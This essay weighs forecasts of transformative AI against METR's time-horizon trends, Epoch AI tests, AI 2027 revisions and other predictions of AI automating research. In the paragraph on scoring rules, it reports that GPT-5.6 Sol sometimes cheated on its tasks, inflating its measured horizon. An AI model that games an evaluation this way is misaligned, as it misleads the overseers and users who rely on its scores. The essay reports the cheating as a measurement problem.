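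Epoch AI made a similar comparison by testing six models on tasks that its own staff do, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra…*. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the Epoch index, but when staff graded their work by hand, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. Models with similar index scores can evidently differ a great deal in their usefulness to a particular employer.

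These results measure how good the models were in late 2026, not how fast they were improving. Earlier models might have scored far lower on the same tasks. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon is a thousandth of programming's and both double every 3.6 months, the field is ten doublings, or three years, behind. If its horizon doubles only once a year, it would take ten years to reach programming's current horizon, and the gap between them would keep growing.

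## What these trends say about forecasts of transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many forecasters conclude that it is near because change is speeding up, but their argument is missing several steps.

A forecaster has to pick a trend, and the trends run at very different speeds. American households took 34 years to become twice as quick at adopting new products. Computing per dollar doubles about every 17 months, and METR's time horizon for AI models doubles about every four months. The forecaster also needs a reason to expect the trend to continue, and a good fit to the past isn't one, as von Foerster's population curve showed. Even a reliable trend gives no date until somebody decides what level counts as transformative. Nobody knows whether AI will become transformative once models can do month-long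 programming tasks, once they can do year-long ones, or only once they can also run a hospital ward. Finally, adoption has to catch up with ability, which took decades for electric motors in factories.

The whole argument can be unlikely even if each of its four steps is likely. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the argument a 24% chance. That figure applies only to the argument, because transformative AI could still arrive soon by another route.

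### From a working week to a working month

In METR's results from November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week. A horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, is log₂(167/40) ≈ 2.06 doublings away. If each doubling takes seven months, roughly the average since 2019, models will reach it in 14 months. If each takes four months, close to the 131 days that METR (2026) found for models since 2023, they will reach it in just over eight months.

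The doubling time might also keep changing. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, then n doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. That total stays below 40 however large n is, so the curve reaches infinity in March 2030, 40 months after November 2026. Infinity on this scale means only that a model would have a 50% chance of completing a task of any length. The table shows how many months after November 2026 each curve reaches task lengths of a month, a year of 2,000 working hours, and a 40-year career.

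| Assumed doubling time | Month-long task | Year-long task | Career-long task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months throughout | 14 | 40 | 77 |
| Four months throughout | 8 | 23 | 44 |
| Four months, then 10% shorter each time | 8 | 18 | 27 |
| Four months, then 10% longer each time | 9 | 29 | 74 |

The last three curves all start at the same speed and reach a month-long task within a few weeks of one another, so they would be very hard to tell apart by the summer of 2027. But their dates for a career-long task range from early 2029 to early 2033. The more progress a forecaster thinks AI still has to make, the more the forecast date depends on which curve they choose, and the data aren't yet sufficient to show which one is right.

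The starting point matters too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. From there, the horizon would reach a month-long task in 27 months if it doubles every seven months, or in 15 months if it doubles every four. But the confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings.

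Scoring rules made an even larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated on its tasks. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. At a four-month doubling time, that gap equals about 18 months of progress. The higher figure exceeds a month of work, though METR doesn't consider its test reliable at that length.

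The doubling time itself is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift the projected date of a month-long horizon by about five months. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might bias the doubling time as well.

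Equal multiples of task length also needn't be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficult METR's tasks are for AI and finds that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models moved through this easier range at about the time the trend seemed to speed up, so the tasks may account for part of the speed-up. The easier range can't explain the growth from five hours to 40 hours in the past year.

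Employers may also want a model that succeeds more than half the time. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt extrapolated that, with a doubling time of 170 days, models would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in four years, in 2029. With a doubling time of 110 days, the same number of doublings would take about two years and seven months, moving the date to early 2028.

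Cotra's forecast shows how hard it is to extrapolate even one year ahead. In January 2026 she expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By March she thought that forecast was much too conservative. The November figure of 40 hours is at the top of her original range, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

### Vinge's window

Vinge (1993) wrote in *Technological Singularity* that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific dates so that people could hold him to them, because others had been promising AI "within thirty years" for thirty years. I. J. Good, whom he quotes, thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century.

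The forecast window depended mostly on hardware. Most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power, that is, between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought single neurons might do far more computing than most people believed, in which case computers at the time could be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain's power.

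Vinge also expected that if no Singularity was coming, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvement. Progress did slow on some measures, but computing per dollar kept growing exponentially. This is only modest evidence in his favour, because hardware could keep improving for decades without anyone discovering how to make it intelligent.

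He took the software problem seriously. In an online discussion in September 1998, he ranked a very sudden Singularity as the most likely outcome and no Singularity as the second most likely. In the second case, people would never get beyond existing ways of writing software and would fail to manage its complexity. His forecast window has four years left, and several current forecasts fall inside it. That window would have looked far less promising in 2015, when the hardware trend was much the same but AI systems could do little outside narrow tasks.

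### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil has long predicted that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that the Singularity will follow in 2045. He also made hundreds of more detailed predictions, and the dates he set for many of them have passed.

People who have graded Kurzweil's predictions disagree widely about their accuracy. In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed his predictions for 2009 and judged 86% of them correct or nearly so. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade the 2009 predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and about 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". When he repeated the exercise in 2020 with the book's predictions for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false.

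Ratings of Kurzweil's forecasts depend a lot on how the judge treats a technology that exists but that few people use. He expected keyboards to be rare by 2019 because people would talk and gesture to their computers instead. By then computers could understand speech quite well, but people still typed. He has predicted the abilities of computers better than how people would use them, and transformative AI depends on both.

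If Kurzweil's errors grow with distance, as his worsening record suggests, his 2045 date for the Singularity deserves less confidence than his 2029 date for human-level AI. The 2029 forecast could also be right and the 2045 one wrong. Kurzweil leaves 16 years between the two events, while people who expect an intelligence explosion usually allow a few years at most. Human-level AI in 2029 would vindicate a forecast that many researchers once thought far too early, but it would not show how soon the Singularity would follow.

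### The case for 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. The project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has since revised its forecasts several times, and its revisions in 2026 mostly moved the dates earlier.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland shortened their estimates of METR's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. They were forecasting the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would find harder to give up than all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's date moved partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he now thought an automated coder would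 need an 80% horizon of one year instead of three.

Their original model also let successive doublings get easier. A good argument for this is that a person who can manage a two-year project can probably manage a four-year one, since both take much the same planning and ability to notice mistakes. If AI models acquire those skills, their horizons could lengthen very quickly. But the forecast depends heavily on this assumption. When one user of the December 2025 version switched it off, so that the horizon grew exponentially with the effective computing power behind each model, the automated coder did not arrive until 2042. The group now prefers other measures to the time horizon, partly because people disagree so much about it.

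In November the group moved its forecasts much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put only a 50% chance on the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029.

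The main reason was METR's investigation of Anthropic. Scores on the company's internal index had been rising about 15 points a year and were now rising about 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), and METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. Progress at 1.9 times the earlier pace is a gain of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. They then forecast the superhuman researcher in several ways.

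| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff say AI gives them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

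The strongest part of the case is that the simpler methods still give 2027 or 2028 without assuming that AI will speed up research any further. The forecast depends only on the recent pace lasting another year or two, not on a curve that goes to infinity.

However, the methods draw on much the same evidence, most of it from one company, so they could all be wrong together. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. This suggests that the model was wrong, the measurement was wrong, or both were. METR's estimate is also very uncertain, so keeping only the model runs that match 1.7 treats a rough guess almost as an observation.

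METR notes that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. METR concluded that growth in computing power for training could not explain the faster pace, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for this. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR also found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. This gives the forecast some support, though a bottleneck may be hard to see before a company reaches it.

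Other evidence that AI helps researchers is easier to inspect. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly gave people either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. Because the models were assigned at random, the difference can't be due to better researchers choosing the better model. But this was one small task with an easily measured result, and few research problems are like that.

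In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

The record of *AI 2027* is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. In November, however, the group estimated that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true, because a scenario can place the start of the feedback too late even if it places the progress before that point too early.

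### Faster research without an explosion

AI could soon take over AI research without causing an intelligence explosion, which would require AI to keep improving itself at a rising rate even if computing power stayed the same. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats these as separate forecasts and thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for AI soon taking over AI research but only moderate evidence for an explosion.

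He divides that feedback into three links. Better models do more research work, more research work increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate improvement in the models has produced a large increase in useful work. The third link looks slightly stronger than it did before.

The second link is the most doubtful. Researchers need computers to run experiments as well as people or AI to design them. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 large experiments a month. Ten times as many AI researchers might choose those experiments better, but they couldn't run 1,000. Davidson points out that more research labour has already roughly doubled the pace without a matching acceleration in computing power, which rules out the strictest versions of this objection, but a shortage of computing power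 could still slow progress later. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, and researchers can't discover those without building such models.

Even if progress does not keep accelerating, he expects full automation of AI research to make it two to three times as fast. At twice the current pace, ten years of AI progress would take five. That might well transform the economy, but a single doubling of speed does not make the intervals between advances keep shrinking.

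### Patel, Erdil and the forecasting panel

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

Patel's main reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. The best argument for generalizing from this is that mathematics was supposed to be hard. It demands long chains of reasoning and new ideas, so if AI can go from helping with it to outdoing experts this quickly, other intellectual work may follow. AI research also resembles mathematics in some ways, since a program can check whether new code runs faster or a new model scores higher. But a program can't easily check whether a research direction was worth choosing.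 Newsroom America reports that *MIT Technology Review* sees the central question about METR's latest results as how far gains on checkable tasks carry over to work where success is slow or hard to confirm.

The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The most persuasive reason for such a late date is that some kinds of work may take much longer to automate than others. Even very capable models would still need to run experiments, and they may have to learn many jobs from data that nobody has collected. Still, a 20% chance within just over two years is very high by most people's standards.

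The longest timelines come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026). In April and May, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

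Their case is essentially that "every occupation" is a very high bar and that confident predictions of sudden change have usually been wrong. The superforecasters' records also add some weight to their forecasts, though those records come mostly from questions that resolved within a year or two. The panel answered before METR investigated Anthropic and before much of the progress that changed Patel's mind, so some members might give earlier dates now.

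These forecasts sound further apart than they are, because they concern different milestones.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can replace all human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Superforecasters | AI beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median, if this century) |
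| AI experts | The same | 2050 (median, if this century) |

A person could expect AI to replace AI researchers in 2029 and the last non-physical occupation in 2045 without contradiction. But some forecasts do disagree about the same event. Lifland and colleagues think AI is about as likely as not to automate all white-collar work before 2028, while the panel's median forecast is around two decades later.

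### When laboratories outrun society

All these milestones describe what AI can do, not how much people use it. In the 1998 discussion in which Vinge ranked his outcomes, the cryptographer Hal Finney suggested that a large gap could open between the two, with new ideas coming out of laboratories "far faster than they can be incorporated into society". Some people would push ahead while others held back, a strain he called "social shear". He therefore thought economic growth might be a poor measure of progress.

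Suppose laboratories produce one useful advance in the first year, then two, four and eight in the next three years, while hospitals can adopt at most two a year. After four years, the laboratories have produced 15 advances and the hospitals use seven. Researchers would see progress double every year, while nurses would see a steady pace from the second year on. Vinge's description of a Singularity might then fit laboratories long before it fit hospitals.

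The economist Robin Hanson replied to Finney that there had always been far more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the rate at which society absorbed change had long limited growth. If Hanson is right, faster invention mainly adds to the number of ideas waiting to be used.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products, adopting them, and slowly reorganizing work around them. Only the first can move as fast as laboratory research. Hospitals, courts and banks have good reasons to be careful, and each has to learn from its own mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

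They also doubt that test scores measure usefulness at work, and recent evidence supports them. Hong found that none of the leading models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* that he was not surprised when the models METR tested did poorly on open-ended tasks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of research task that AI completes at 80% reliability inside OpenAI and Google with the length expected from the models' test scores and METR's trend. The expected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real research work would be about 20 months behind the tests if task lengths in both doubled every four months. But Naam finds that between June and October 2026 OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, so the delay is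 probably getting longer. Because his expected lengths are extrapolations, they could exaggerate the gap.

One good reply from supporters of short timelines is that AI companies don't have to wait for the rest of society to adopt AI. They are eager to use their own products, they can reorganize quickly, and a mistake in an experiment rarely hurts anyone. AI research could therefore speed up while hospitals and courts barely change. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to how soon the results reach everyone else.

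The other reply is that a sufficiently capable AI might do much of the work of adoption itself. A firm that bought electric motors had to redesign its factory around them, but an AI that could read the firm's manuals, learn from its staff and fix its own mistakes might fit into the existing organization more like a new employee. This would remove some of the delay, but not the delays caused by law, physical construction or people's reluctance to trust a machine. The reply also assumes abilities that current models don't reliably have, so it supports rapid adoption only after AI has improved considerably.

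### How much each kind of evidence should change a forecast

An observation should change a forecast only if it is more likely under one outcome than the other. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within ten years, or odds of 1 to 4. If an observation is twice as likely when transformative AI is near as when it isn't, the odds become 2 to 4, or 33%. If it is equally likely either way, the chance stays at 20%, even if the observation is striking.

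The ratios below are rough judgements and not measurements.

| Evidence | How much likelier if transformative AI is near | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Households adopt new products faster than in 1946 | 1 (equally likely) | 20% |
| AI companies launch models every two months | 1.1 | 22% |
| More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week | 1.2 | 23% |
| American productivity grows at an ordinary rate | 0.8 | 17% |
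| AI completes week-long programming tasks | 2 | 33% |
| AI substantially speeds up AI research | 4 | 50% |

Faster household adoption is almost no evidence that transformative AI is near, because people buy new products sooner as they get richer either way. Frequent product launches are almost as weak as evidence, since competition can explain them. ChatGPT's popularity shows that people find AI useful, which is a little more likely if AI is about to become much more useful, but free services that run on phones people already own spread quickly anyway. Ordinary productivity growth is slight evidence against a near date. It would be much stronger evidence if people didn't take time to put AI's new abilities to use.

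Longer programming tasks matter more, because a model that could do only five-minute tasks would be far from transformative. Even so, AI could become excellent at work that a program can check and remain mediocre at other work.

AI that speeds up AI research is different because it gives a reason for the trend to continue. It would be surprising to see this if transformative AI were decades away, but it could still happen, because Davidson's bottlenecks could stop the feedback early. The evidence so far is less certain than the table assumes. Suppose a reader's estimate would be 50% if METR's account is right and 20% if it is wrong. If the reader gives the account a 60% chance of being right, the estimate should be 38%.

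Multiplying the ratios together would count the same improvement in programming three times, because METR's horizon, the Epoch index and the reports from Anthropic all partly reflect it. A more independent test would be whether a company's progress keeps accelerating when its AI researchers improve but its supply of chips does not.
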